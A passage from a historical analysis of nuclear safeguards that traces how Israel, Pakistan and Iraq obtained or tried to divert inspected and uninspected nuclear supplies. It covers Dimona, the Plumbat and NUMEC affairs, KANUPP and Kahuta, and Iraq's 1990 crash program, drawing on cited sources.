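The matter then rested for a quarter of a century. In October 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described its weapons work to the London Sunday Times. A month later the Wisconsin Project published a study that informed the Norwegian public of the inspection right, according to the group's *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*. Norway asked for an inspection in March 1987. Israel replied that it could not easily tell the Norwegian water from other heavy water it had imported, according to a critical article in the Oslo newspaper Arbeiderbladet, *Israel's Answer a Fabrication*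 (1987). Mixing does make heavy water harder to account for, but inspecting everything the reactor produced would have solved that problem, and Israel would not allow it. JTA reported that Peres, by then foreign minister, refused the request in person when he met Norway's prime minister that April. Israel's final rejection followed in September.

In 1991 Norway bought back 10.5 tons of the heavy water, and its right to inspect ended with the purchase. The official explanation was that the reactor had used up the other 9.5 tons. Over the 28 years since start-up, that is a loss of a little over 2 percent a year, about seven times the rate the designers of CIRUS had allowed for, though a leaky reactor could lose that much. The settlement did not establish what Israel had made with the water.

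Whether this sale counts as inspected depends on the definition. If a contractual right to inspect is enough, Israel diverted a safeguarded supply to make the plutonium for its first weapons, which would be a very serious exception to the claim that states almost never diverted inspected goods. But no Norwegian inspector ever saw the reactor running, so the case provides little evidence about whether inspection works and fits better with the uninspected supplies. Classifying it that way means the claim holds only for goods that inspectors actually went to see.

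### American guests at Dimona

The United States sent eight teams to Dimona between 1961 and 1969, by the count of Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*. They went in May 1961, in September 1962 and then once a year from 1964. (Jewish Virtual Library gives nine.)

The 1962 visit was improvised and so poor that officials began seeking a regular system. President Kennedy wanted two visits a year. State Department officials had pointed out that, without inspection, Israel could unload the reactor every six months to maximize the fuel suitable for weapons-grade plutonium. In July 1963 Kennedy warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle but never committed to two a year.

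Israel had plenty of time to prepare for the American visits. It sent the invitation for January 1964 more than five weeks ahead, and Eshkol set the 1965 date almost eight weeks ahead. Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, list what the State Department wanted for the 1965 visit: at least two days on site, full access to the reactor and its operating records, independent measurements, and a check on the location and use of any plutonium. Eshkol rejected these terms, saying the Americans must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", and Washington did not contest this. The visit lasted about ten hours. The Israelis ended it in the late afternoon, before the Americans had seen inside every building, and treated questions about uranium bought abroad as off limits.

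The teams were nevertheless confident. In 1964 they believed they had inspected every significant facility. In 1965 they saw "no near term possibility of a weapons development program", though they wanted a visit at least once a year. The 1966 team allowed for a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium since the previous visit, less than half a significant quantity. In April 1967 the team stated flatly that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. About a month later, Israel assembled two or three devices with plutonium cores made at Dimona.

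Trained scientists visited Dimona every year and missed the six-story plant beneath it, partly because the staff spent weeks before each visit disguising the site. The cover story also gave the Israelis an answer to awkward questions about reprocessing. Ben-Gurion had told Kennedy in 1961 that Israel planned a small pilot plant for reprocessing, and in 1964 the hosts told the team they had postponed it indefinitely and showed them the space set aside for it.

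American assumptions also helped Israel conceal its reprocessing. Analysts thought that Israel would need a fresh political decision and about two more years to build a reprocessing plant, and they were fairly sure they would notice. The visitors could not audit the fuel, so they had no independent way to test these assumptions. Dimona's director told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel was in fact reprocessing the reactor's irradiated core every six months. An inspector who could count the fuel going into the reactor and track it after it came out would have had a good chance of catching the lie.

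Algie Wells, an AEC official, warned in 1963 that visitors without access to the plant's internal records could not give assurance that Israel was keeping its nuclear material out of military use. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a secret American report of December 1960 that correctly included a reprocessing plant in the Dimona project, but later estimates treated the question as open. In February 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that such a plant was finished or nearly so. The State Department's intelligence arm found some of what they said plausible and wanted the April team to look into it, but it isn't clear whether the team saw the report.

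The visits lacked almost everything that makes up safeguards, so none of this was a failure of safeguards as such. They may have been worse than no visits at all, because President Johnson spent months in 1964 persuading Eshkol to let him use the visitors' reports to reassure Egypt that Dimona was peaceful.

### The inspected reactor at Soreq

The United States properly inspected one Israeli reactor, a 1-megawatt research reactor at Soreq that it had supplied under Atoms for Peace. The reactor started in June 1960. American inspectors visited about every six months, and IAEA safeguards applied from the mid-1960s. No diversion from Soreq is publicly known.

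Israel, however, had little reason to risk being caught diverting material from Soreq when it had Dimona. Soreq's fuel was 93 percent enriched, so it contained very little of the uranium-238 from which plutonium forms, and a reactor of that size holds only a few kilograms of fuel that could be used directly in a weapon. By the usual rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, Dimona could make about 7 kg in 300 days of operation at 24 megawatts, close to a significant quantity each year.

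The inspected reactor at Soreq also helped to hide the uninspected one at Dimona for a while, without anyone breaking a rule at Soreq. Cohen and Burr describe the American package as camouflage for the French one. When Bergmann mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor to an American diplomat in April 1958, US intelligence assumed he meant Soreq and did not follow it up. In December 1960 the head of the CIA complained that Israel was deliberately confusing the two sites.

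### The Plumbat affair

Dimona also needed uranium. Between 1960 and 1963, Argentina sold 116 tons of concentrate that ended up in Israel, according to sales records and an Argentine official's account published by the National Security Archive. The next large consignment linked to Israel disappeared at sea.

On 17 November 1968 the freighter Scheersberg A left Antwerp with 560 drums holding 200 tons of uranium concentrate, officially bound for Genoa. It docked at Iskenderun in Turkey on 2 December, riding high in the water and without the uranium. Time's *Uranium* put the cargo's value at $3.7 million. A small West German chemical firm had bought it, supposedly for processing by a company in Milan. The name "Plumbat" comes from the label on the drums.

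Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, supervised the uranium under its own safeguards. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, explains that Euratom made plant operators report their stocks and movements of material, and checked one plant's shipments against another's receipts. The check worked, but slowly. Two months after the ship sailed, Euratom asked the Milan company whether the uranium had arrived and learned that it had not. But *Time* found that the inquiry then made no further progress. Euratom had no police powers, and a West German investigation stopped abruptly in 1969 for reasons nobody has explained. The European authorities kept the loss quiet until 1977.

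All of that is documented, but the claim that Israel took the uranium is an inference, though a widely accepted one. Journalists traced the ship's purchase and crew changes, and concluded that Israeli agents had moved the drums to another vessel between Cyprus and Turkey. Roger Mattson, an American nuclear engineer who has studied Israel's uranium supplies, names the intelligence officer Rafi Eitan as the organizer. Israel denied responsibility, and Euratom never established where the cargo went.

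Whoever took the uranium, this was a diversion of material under safeguards, so it counts as an exception, though a limited one. The concentrate was natural uranium, useless for a bomb without a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Israel had obtained both through uninspected supply. It was still valuable, because Dimona would need perhaps 10 to 15 tons a year at its declared power to make weapons-grade plutonium, so 200 tons could have lasted more than a decade. Euratom's accounts revealed the loss, but far too late to recover the uranium.

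### The missing uranium at NUMEC

The other disputed loss involves material much closer to weapons use. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, or NUMEC, made reactor fuel at Apollo, Pennsylvania, from HEU that belonged to the US government. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* collects the declassified records. In 1965 AEC staff found a shortage, and by the following spring they had put the total since the plant began operating at 178 kg of uranium-235. Known processing losses accounted for about half. The staff could not explain the other 93.8 kg, which is nearly four significant quantities.

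The shortage had grown to 463 kg by the time the plant stopped processing HEU in 1978. Workers cleaning up the site recovered 95 kg, and measurements suggested that another 31 kg had lodged in the walls and floors. So more than a quarter of the missing uranium had never left the building, which gives some support to an innocent explanation, but 337 kg remained unaccounted for.

American companies paid for the uranium they lost, and the AEC relied mostly on that to keep them careful. Its domestic controls were not designed to detect theft. At an internal briefing in February 1966, AEC staff admitted that the accounts rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion.

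The evidence for theft is circumstantial but not flimsy. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had frequent dealings with Israeli officials, several of them intelligence officers. Four Israelis, including Eitan, visited the plant in September 1968, although most of the early shortage predated their visit. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen workers load what looked like HEU canisters onto a truck, with shipping papers for Israel. He came forward fifteen years after the event and after losing his job at the plant.

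The most important evidence is a CIA finding of HEU near Dimona, apparently from environmental samples. Mattson argues that it was 97.7 percent enriched, a grade that only one American plant produced, exclusively for naval fuel of the kind NUMEC processed. The HEU that the United States had legally sent to Soreq was 93 percent enriched. If Mattson is right about the grade, the innocent explanations are mostly ruled out, but the CIA has not released the analysis. Only one document in his collection reports American-made uranium in Israel, a 1978 note by Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman. In the same note, Seaborg raises the possibility that the uranium came from an official sale.

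Shapiro "emphatically" denied any diversion when the FBI interviewed him in 1977, and prosecutors never charged him. Charles Keller, who led the AEC's outside checks on the plant's accounts, blamed sloppy operations but added that a thief would want exactly that kind of plant. In 1977, President Carter's national security adviser told Carter that one was left with a personal judgment "based on instinct". The CIA told US regulators in 1978 that it had no hard evidence but considered a diversion likely. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) were persuaded that Israel did. In *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, Gilinsky considers the theft proved beyond reasonable doubt. That conclusion seems too strong while the CIA's analysis remains secret, but theft is at least a serious possibility.

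Even a proven theft would not be a failure of supplier safeguards, because the United States had not exported this uranium and only domestic controls applied to it. It would add theft to the ways states have got around inspection. It would not change where Israel's first weapons came from, since the devices of 1967 used plutonium from Dimona. The CIA said it had no hard intelligence linking NUMEC to any later Israeli weapons made with uranium.

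## Pakistan: an inspected power reactor and a separate enrichment plant

Pakistan's two reactors were both foreign, and both were under IAEA inspection, so it had no equivalent of CIRUS or Dimona. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them*, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered his leading scientists in January 1972, a month after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war, and told them to build a bomb. Pakistan is therefore a clearer test of safeguards than India or Israel, because its government plainly wanted weapons and its only large source of plutonium was an imported reactor under inspection.

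### The reactor and its agreement

Pakistan's imported power reactor was the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant, or KANUPP, a 137-megawatt station completed in 1972 that ran on natural uranium and heavy water. Canada sold Pakistan the reactor and its fuel, and the United States supplied the heavy water, according to Spector's *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (1984). Pakistan's other reactor, a small American research reactor, had been running since 1965. Spector thought it had helped the weapons program only by training technicians.

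The IAEA took over KANUPP's inspection from Canada in October 1969, before the plant was finished. *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (IAEA, 1969) contains a peaceful-use pledge and covers the reactor, the Canadian supplies and any plutonium that Pakistan made with them. It also covers fuel from elsewhere while that fuel is in the reactor, and the plutonium formed in it stays under inspection afterwards. These terms were stricter than Canada's 1960 terms for CIRUS, which had let India keep the plutonium from Indian fuel outside the audit. But the agreement does not cover a factory where Pakistan might make its own fuel.

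On 23 December 1976 Canada ended its cooperation and stopped sending fuel, heavy water, spare parts and technical information, according to FAS's *Karachi / KANUPP*. Pakistan had refused to accept inspection of its whole nuclear program. The IAEA continued to inspect KANUPP, which a Pakistani official has since described as voluntary restraint. *Pakistan's NSG Application*, published by the Indian think tank IDSA, calls that description a fabrication. The 1969 agreement partly supports the Pakistani version, because any party could end it on six months' notice, although plutonium that the reactor had already produced would have stayed under inspection.

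Canada's cutoff inadvertently gave Pakistan a good reason to make its own fuel. Pakistan's fuel production made the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material less reliable at the one large plant the agency could inspect.

### What the IAEA could not verify

While all of KANUPP's fuel came from Canada, inspectors could easily account for it. They knew how many bundles had arrived, and they could count the fresh fuel, the used fuel and the fuel in the reactor. In September 1980 Pakistan announced that it had finished a fuel factory at Chashma, which it would not let the IAEA inspect. From then on, Pakistan could in principle run undeclared bundles through the reactor without changing the official count. This would have been misuse of an inspected plant. KANUPP was well suited to it because, as at Rajasthan, operators could remove fuel early without shutting the reactor down.

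The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers* (December 1981) reports that pairs of 8 mm film cameras in sealed boxes photographed the used-fuel pond and a decontamination bay every eight to ten minutes. The IAEA wanted to move some cameras and add others, particularly where staff serviced the fueling machine, because someone might remove a fuel bundle from the plant there. It also asked for more visits, for permission to take film back to Vienna, and above all for "bundle counters", new devices that would automatically record fuel going in and out.

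Pakistan refused for months, asking why the agency had singled it out when India also made its own fuel. IAEA officials replied that India would accept such measures only if Pakistan did. Pakistan then accepted smaller measures, including some extra cameras, more frequent inspections and a treatment to protect the cameras from the coastal humidity, but it still refused the counters.

In September 1981 the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told his board in private that he could no longer guarantee the reliability of inspections in some countries. He named no countries, but people in the room told The Christian Science Monitor that everyone knew he mainly meant Pakistan. Spector, who dates the warning to October, calls it the first of its kind in the agency's history. *Diversion of nuclear fuel for arms may go undetected, U.S. admits* (Ruby, 1981) reports that in December the American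 ambassador to the IAEA, Richard Kennedy, told senators that inspectors would be able to detect a diversion in Pakistan only after they had new cameras and visited more often.

The dispute lasted another fifteen months. In July 1982 General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, told an American envoy there were limits to how far he would go with the IAEA, according to a US State Department cable (1982). In November Pakistan agreed to most of the new equipment, and by March 1983 the IAEA considered the reactor properly safeguarded again.

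Eklund's successor, Hans Blix, told the General Assembly that inspectors had found no sign of diversion in 1981 but could not fully verify two cases, according to the United Nations' *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982). The IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1982* (1983) repeats the reservation for 1982 and adds that effective verification had since resumed. Neither document names Pakistan, though KANUPP was almost certainly one of the two cases. With the new equipment, inspectors could again provide assurance from then on, but they could not use it to determine what had happened in the previous thirty months.

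Several accounts pointed to diversion. American officials said that surveillance equipment failed too often and that used fuel was hard to account for. An Indian diplomat told the Monitor that India had evidence of fuel being irradiated for only short periods, but Munir Khan, the head of Pakistan's program, denied this. An archivist's summary of the CIA's *Warning Report* (1981) refers to an IAEA report that Pakistan had "diverted plutonium", but the IAEA itself said only that it could not verify that no diversion had occurred. Equipment had failed at the plant before. According to the US State Department's *IAEA Safeguards in Pakistan* (1978), a former inspector said in 1978 that a camera had broken down there, apparently without the Pakistanis noticing, though he doubted they had the skill for a significant diversion.

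Spector thought Pakistan could not have diverted enough plutonium for more than one or two devices, if it diverted any, and his estimate is the best available limit. In normal operation KANUPP produced about 24 kg of plutonium a year, or three significant quantities. But it ran only intermittently until September 1982, the new factory had reportedly made only trivial amounts of fuel, and inspectors were still visiting. Even Spector's limit seems high. If KANUPP's bundles were about the size of those at Rajasthan, Pakistan would have needed around a thousand of them, lightly irradiated, for one significant quantity. It also had no working plant to extract the plutonium.

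### The French reprocessing plant

In 1978, while awaiting execution, Bhutto wrote a testament in which he listed the trained scientists and the Karachi reactor that Pakistan already had. He added, "All we needed was the nuclear reprocessing plant." So the man who started the program expected an inspected reactor to be part of it.

He opened talks with France in 1973. In October 1974, five months after India's test, the French firm SGN signed a detailed contract for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. SGN belonged to the Saint-Gobain group, which had built Israel's reprocessing plant. The Chashma plant was larger than Pakistan's electricity plans justified. Each year it could handle 100 tons of used fuel, more than five times what KANUPP discharged, and extract perhaps 150 kg of plutonium.

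France, under American pressure, made inspection a condition in 1975. The IAEA's board approved the terms in February 1976, with the United States voting in favor. Dawn reported that Bhutto announced the approval in Ottawa and said Pakistan had no interest in a nuclear explosion. Besides the supplied plant, the terms also required IAEA inspection of any other plant Pakistan built using the same process. In 1978 David Fischer, a senior IAEA official, told American diplomats that this covered any such plant operating after June 1976, even if Pakistan had designed or built it earlier.

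Fischer's reading mattered for New Labs, a smaller reprocessing plant that Pakistan was building near Rawalpindi with help from SGN and a Belgian company. The plant could extract 10 to 20 kg of plutonium a year, and Pakistan refused to let anyone inspect it. If Fischer was right and the plant used the French process, running it without telling the IAEA would have made it an undeclared facility, even though Pakistan had never joined the NPT.

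The United States then decided that inspection was not enough. *Nuclear Policies in Transition* explains that France had attached rigorous safeguards to the sale, and that the dispute was over whether any country should export a plant that gives its owner direct access to weapons material. In 1976 Congress barred aid to countries that imported reprocessing or enrichment technology without accepting inspection of their whole nuclear program. That August Kissinger offered Bhutto a hundred attack aircraft to drop the purchase, but Bhutto refused. Kissinger also asked the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, to cancel the sale, and Chirac refused.

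France stopped offering new reprocessing plants in December 1976 but still meant to deliver Pakistan's. In mid-1977, after American officials produced new evidence that Pakistan wanted the plant for weapons, France began trying to delay the deal and add conditions. In August 1978 it stopped work under the contract, although SGN staff went on helping at the site until late 1979. Pakistan still had blueprints but made little progress with them. Stopping the sale took roughly four years of pressure, even though it was public knowledge.

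### Kahuta

Pakistan had started on uranium enrichment before France backed out, apparently without American officials knowing. From 1972 to 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm connected to an enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. The plant belonged to Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate isotopes, to enrich uranium for power stations. A Dutch government investigation later found that Khan had obtained secret design information and lists of equipment and passed them to Pakistan. Pakistani buyers were using the lists before he left the Netherlands.

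Pakistan built a pilot plant and then a full-scale one at Kahuta, near Islamabad. It bought parts from Swiss, British and Dutch companies. A West German firm, without the required export license, sold it a plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Many of the other purchases were arguably legal because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list named complete nuclear equipment but left out many of its industrial components. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the British order was discovered when an official at a British nuclear fuel company noticed that it matched his own order. The supplier had believed the equipment was for textile looms.

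The United States and Britain then lobbied other governments to block such sales. The US arms control agency claimed that tighter controls had set enrichment back two years, according to the Wilson Center. The agency was assessing its own government's campaign, but a delay of about that length is plausible.

Kahuta also needed uranium that the IAEA was not tracking. Pakistan bought some uranium directly from Niger, but the terms allowed its use only in inspected plants. Niger also sold 450 tons to Libya, apparently believing that Libya's membership of the NPT guaranteed inspection. But Libya had not yet concluded the safeguards agreement that the treaty requires, and according to press accounts it passed as much as 100 tons on to Pakistan.

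In January 1979 American analysts thought Pakistan might test a uranium device in 1983 or 1984, according to the National Security Archive (2010). The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in 1981 State Department intelligence expected Pakistan to have too little material for a test before 1983. Other American sources told The Christian Science Monitor that year that the centrifuges needed at least another decade of work, so the newspaper treated KANUPP as the urgent danger. In February 1984 Khan announced that Pakistan could enrich uranium.

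That June, Senator Alan Cranston said Kahuta had 1,000 centrifuges, enough to make 15 kg of HEU a year. At that rate, Pakistan would need nearly two years to make a significant quantity. American officials disagreed that summer over a report that Pakistan had already produced weapons-grade uranium. Pakistan had taken about nine years to get from Khan's theft to a working plant, and it did not test a weapon until May 1998.

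### Khushab

Pakistan had to build another reactor to produce plutonium outside inspection. The first heavy-water reactor at Khushab, in Punjab, started in 1998, about 25 years after KANUPP. Estimates usually put its thermal output at about 50 megawatts. Three more reactors followed by the mid-2010s, and the IAEA inspects none of the four.

The source of Khushab's first load of heavy water is uncertain. Pakistan has its own production plants, but in the late 1990s it was also suspected of using heavy water that China had supplied for KANUPP. Nobody has published proof. Whether such a transfer would have been diversion depends on details that are not public. The 1969 agreement lists heavy water from Canada, but covers heavy water from other suppliers only while it is inside an inspected plant. Pakistan might therefore have moved unused Chinese heavy water to Khushab without breaching that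 agreement, although it could still have broken a promise to China.

### How indigenous the program was

Pakistani officials often describe their nuclear industry as self-reliant. Shabbir writes in *Experience in CANDU Fuel for KANUPP and Establishment of Supporting Facilities* that KANUPP has run on "indigenously produced fuel" since August 1990. The word "indigenously" needs some care, as this list shows.

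| Part of the program | Where it came from | Inspected? |
|---|---|---|
| KANUPP | Bought from Canada, with American heavy water | Yes |
| KANUPP's fuel | Canada until 1976, a Pakistani factory from 1980 | In the reactor and afterwards, not at the factory |
| New Labs | Built in Pakistan with French and Belgian help | No |
| Centrifuge designs | Stolen from Urenco | No |
| Centrifuge parts | Largely bought in Western Europe | No |
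| Uranium conversion plant | Bought from a West German firm | No |
| Uranium for Kahuta | Pakistani mines and, reportedly, Niger through Libya | No |
| Khushab reactors | Built in Pakistan, source of the first heavy water uncertain | No |

Spector thought that even the fuel factory probably had foreign help. In October 1981 US customs officers arrested a retired Pakistani colonel at a New York airport as he tried to smuggle out zirconium, the metal that encases KANUPP's fuel. The weapon design may also have been partly foreign. A 1984 press report said China had given Pakistan the design of a bomb that China had tested in 1966.

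Pakistan supplied the workforce, the construction and the long effort to make the machines run. Even with stolen drawings and imported parts, Kahuta had serious start-up problems, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The plant was "home-built" in the sense that no government sold Pakistan an enrichment plant, but that does not mean Pakistan could have built one in the same time without Urenco's designs and European suppliers.

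### What inspection at KANUPP achieved

All of Pakistan's used fuel was under IAEA inspection, so other governments would have assumed that any plutonium separated at New Labs came from a safeguards violation. The United States could therefore threaten Pakistan over reprocessing. In April 1982 it warned that reprocessing would put American aid at risk, and in December President Reagan told Zia not to violate safeguards or reprocess without inspection, according to State Department records. New Labs was nearly complete in 1980 but apparently still idle in mid-1984.

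The Khushab site is the clearest sign that Pakistan was restrained from using KANUPP's plutonium. At the rule-of-thumb rate of one gram per megawatt-day, the first reactor there could make about 15 kg of plutonium in 300 days at full power, well below KANUPP's normal yearly output. Pakistan would have had little reason to spend years building it if it could have used KANUPP's plutonium freely. American aid was part of the reason for this restraint, because Pakistan had a $3.2 billion program to lose.

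The inspections at KANUPP did not cover the enrichment plant at Kahuta, which used no material or equipment from KANUPP. Inspectors also could not control the spread of expertise. Bhutto wrote that he had given the highest priority to training nuclear scientists abroad, and running KANUPP gave Pakistani staff experience they could use elsewhere.

KANUPP shut down permanently on 1 August 2021, according to *Nuclear Power Is Not Just Economics*. Pakistan now generates nuclear power with Chinese reactors under IAEA inspection. The agency has approved a separate safeguards agreement for the newest, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. It still does not inspect Kahuta or Khushab.

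## Iraq: the plan to seize inspected reactor fuel

Unlike India, Israel and Pakistan, Iraq joined the NPT, in 1969, and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Yet it came closer to making a weapon from inspected supplies than any other state is known to have come. In August 1990, soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its government ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from its foreign-supplied reactor fuel and build a bomb with it. The scientists had finished or nearly finished the extraction plant, but had not yet extracted any uranium, when coalition aircraft bombed the plant in January 1991.

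### The fuel at Tuwaitha

Iraq kept the fuel at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center, near Baghdad. The Soviet Union had supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor there, the IRT-5000, and France had supplied a 0.8-megawatt one, Tammuz-2. France had also sold Iraq a 40-megawatt reactor called Osirak, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981 before it started up.

Published figures for the fuel disagree, mostly because they count different things. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate's *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997) gives 127 kg of uranium, but that includes fuel of every enrichment. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* gives about 25 kg, roughly what Iraq could have extracted from the most accessible fuel. The fullest account is the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), a report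 to the UN Security Council. It puts the HEU at nearly 50 kg before the reactors used any of it. By 1990 the main groups of fuel were these:

| Condition | Main supplier | Enrichment when new | Fuel elements | Uranium-235 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Soviet Union | 80 percent | 69 | about 11.3 kg |
| Lightly irradiated | France | 93 percent | 38 | about 11.1 kg |
| Heavily irradiated | Soviet Union | 80 percent | 96 | about 10 kg |

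The IAEA gives a combined figure of 22.4 kg of uranium-235 for the first two rows. Its 1993 report, *The Implementation of Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715*, records 11.3 kg for the fresh fuel, which leaves 11.1 kg for the other row. This split is consistent with the enrichments. At 80 percent enrichment, 11.3 kg of uranium-235 corresponds to about 14 kg of uranium, and at 93 percent, 11.1 kg corresponds to about 12 kg. The total of 26 kg matches the IAEA's figure for the HEU in those two groups.

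The fresh and lightly irradiated fuel together held about nine-tenths of a significant quantity, which is 25 kg, and the heavily irradiated fuel brought the total to about 1.3 significant quantities. That last 10 kg would have been much harder to get, because heavily irradiated fuel is dangerously radioactive and Iraq would have lost more of the uranium while separating it.

Iraq had another inspected stock, 1,767 kg of uranium from Italy enriched to only 2.6 percent. It could not be used in a weapon without further enrichment, but it could have reduced the work Iraq's own enrichment plants had to do.

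### Six months between inspections

Iraqi officials later said the plan came from General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran the ministry in charge of the weapons programs. Albright, who took part in the later inspections, dates the order to mid-August 1990 in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997) and says the aim was to have a weapon within six months. Iraq was years away from making enough HEU itself, and the inspected fuel was a faster way to get material for one bomb.

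Inspectors visited Tuwaitha about every six months. According to the IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1995), the staff had orders to start extracting the uranium right after the visit due in November 1990 and to finish before the next one, so that the agency would find out as late as possible. The inspectors came on 19 and 20 November and verified the fuel. Iraq expected to process the fresh and lightly irradiated elements in two or three months, well before the next visit was due. A loss at Tuwaitha could have gone unnoticed for half a year, far longer than the two to three weeks the IAEA was aiming for in 1983.

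Engineers designed, built and installed the extraction plant in little more than three months and tested it with natural uranium in December. According to the Iraqi account in the IAEA's 1997 report, the plant was ready for HEU in early January 1991, and the staff had asked Kamel for permission to start but he had not given it. They had removed the end pieces from three fuel elements and left the rest of the fuel alone. The IAEA's 1995 report says Iraq finished the equipment at the end of January, after the bombing began on 17 January. The agency had read far more of Iraq's documents by 1997, so the earlier date is probably more reliable, but both dates come from Iraqi officials.

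The bombing badly damaged the building that housed the plant. NTI says the coalition did not know it was interrupting a crash program. Iraq kept going at first, and its engineers redesigned the plant on a smaller scale, for the fresh fuel only, at a less damaged site.

Other parts of the plan were much further behind. Iraq wanted to enrich some of the uranium again in 50 centrifuges, but it had not assembled any of them, and the IAEA called the timetable for that part utopian.

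The IAEA estimated in 1995 that, if everything had worked, Iraq could have had enough HEU for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. Iraqi specialists said they could not have assembled the device before the end of 1992, but Albright thinks Iraq might have finished one in the summer or at the end of 1991. The disagreement persisted, and a speaker at the Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that estimates of how close Iraq had been to a bomb ranged from months to three or four years.

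### How the plan came to light

The ceasefire terms gave the IAEA sweeping rights in Iraq, and its first team arrived in May 1991. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that Iraqi staff had taken the irradiated HEU away from Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them measure it. The inspectors accounted for all of the fuel. Aircraft flew the fresh Soviet fuel out in November 1991, and the last irradiated fuel left in February 1994.

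The fuel accounts therefore balanced, and for four years nobody outside Iraq seems to have known how close Iraq had come to diverting the fuel. Inspectors had seized program documents in September 1991, but these stopped at May 1990. Iraqi officials explained the gap by saying that the invasion of Kuwait had almost stopped work.

On 8 August 1995 Kamel fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, presumably expecting him to talk, invited the IAEA to Baghdad, disclosed the crash program within two weeks and blamed him for hiding it. It also announced that it had found weapons documents at a farm it said belonged to his family. The documents came to about 689,000 pages, four-fifths of them on the nuclear program.

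The IAEA judged the crash program a further breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement. The program was not a diversion, because all the fuel was still there. A count of proven diversions would leave the episode out, which is a good reason not to rely on that count alone.

### The enrichment program that inspectors missed

Iraq's larger effort did not depend on the inspected fuel. Its leaders said they turned to secret enrichment because of the Israeli raid on Osirak. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the program, insisted to inspectors that Iraq had followed every safeguards rule at that reactor. Davis and Kay, who had both served on inspection teams in Iraq, wrote in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that such conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavor. In 1979, according to Albright, Iraqi scientists calculated that Osirak could make at most 2 kg of plutonium a year, while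 Israeli estimates were about four times as high. Whether Iraq would have misused the reactor is still unknown.

Iraq's main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply. The United States had used it during the Second World War, then abandoned it and declassified much of the technology. Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and built a copy itself at Ash Sharqat. Davis and Kay thought the whole secret program might have cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

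Tarmiya was supposed to make about 15 kg of HEU a year with 70 main separators, but only eight were running when the war began, and those kept breaking down. The IAEA thought Iraq would have needed extraordinary luck to produce its first 15 kg there before 1994. It concluded that Iraq had made no more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

A second effort used centrifuges and moved faster because Iraq had bought outside help. From August 1988, German experts sold it classified drawings, technical reports and components. Some of the documents described early Urenco-type centrifuges, the family of designs that Khan had taken to Pakistan. Iraq hoped to have 1,000 centrifuges running in 1994, enough to produce 10 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

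Some of the raw uranium also came from abroad. The IAEA's 1997 report shows that Iraq and Portugal told the agency about Portuguese shipments. Iraq did not report about 24 tons of uranium dioxide from Brazil or a second shipment of concentrate from Niger. Neither Brazil nor Niger belonged to the NPT at the time or had to report the sales to the IAEA. Iraq used 3.6 tons of the Brazilian material in its secret work, along with uranium it recovered from its own phosphate deposits.

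Much of the early research took place at Tuwaitha, where inspectors came twice a year but visited only the declared reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne says these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so in any country, and Davis and Kay found no record that any NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services. Those services and most outside experts had wrongly dismissed electromagnetic separation as obsolete.

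Inspectors exposed the program only after a war, with the help of a defector and satellite photographs. Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the first inspectors there noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. A defector then described the separation project, and satellite photographs showed Iraqis moving large metal discs, which turned out to be magnets. On 28 June 1991, inspectors who had been refused entry to a military camp chased a convoy leaving by the back and photographed about a hundred trucks carrying the equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program on 7 July.

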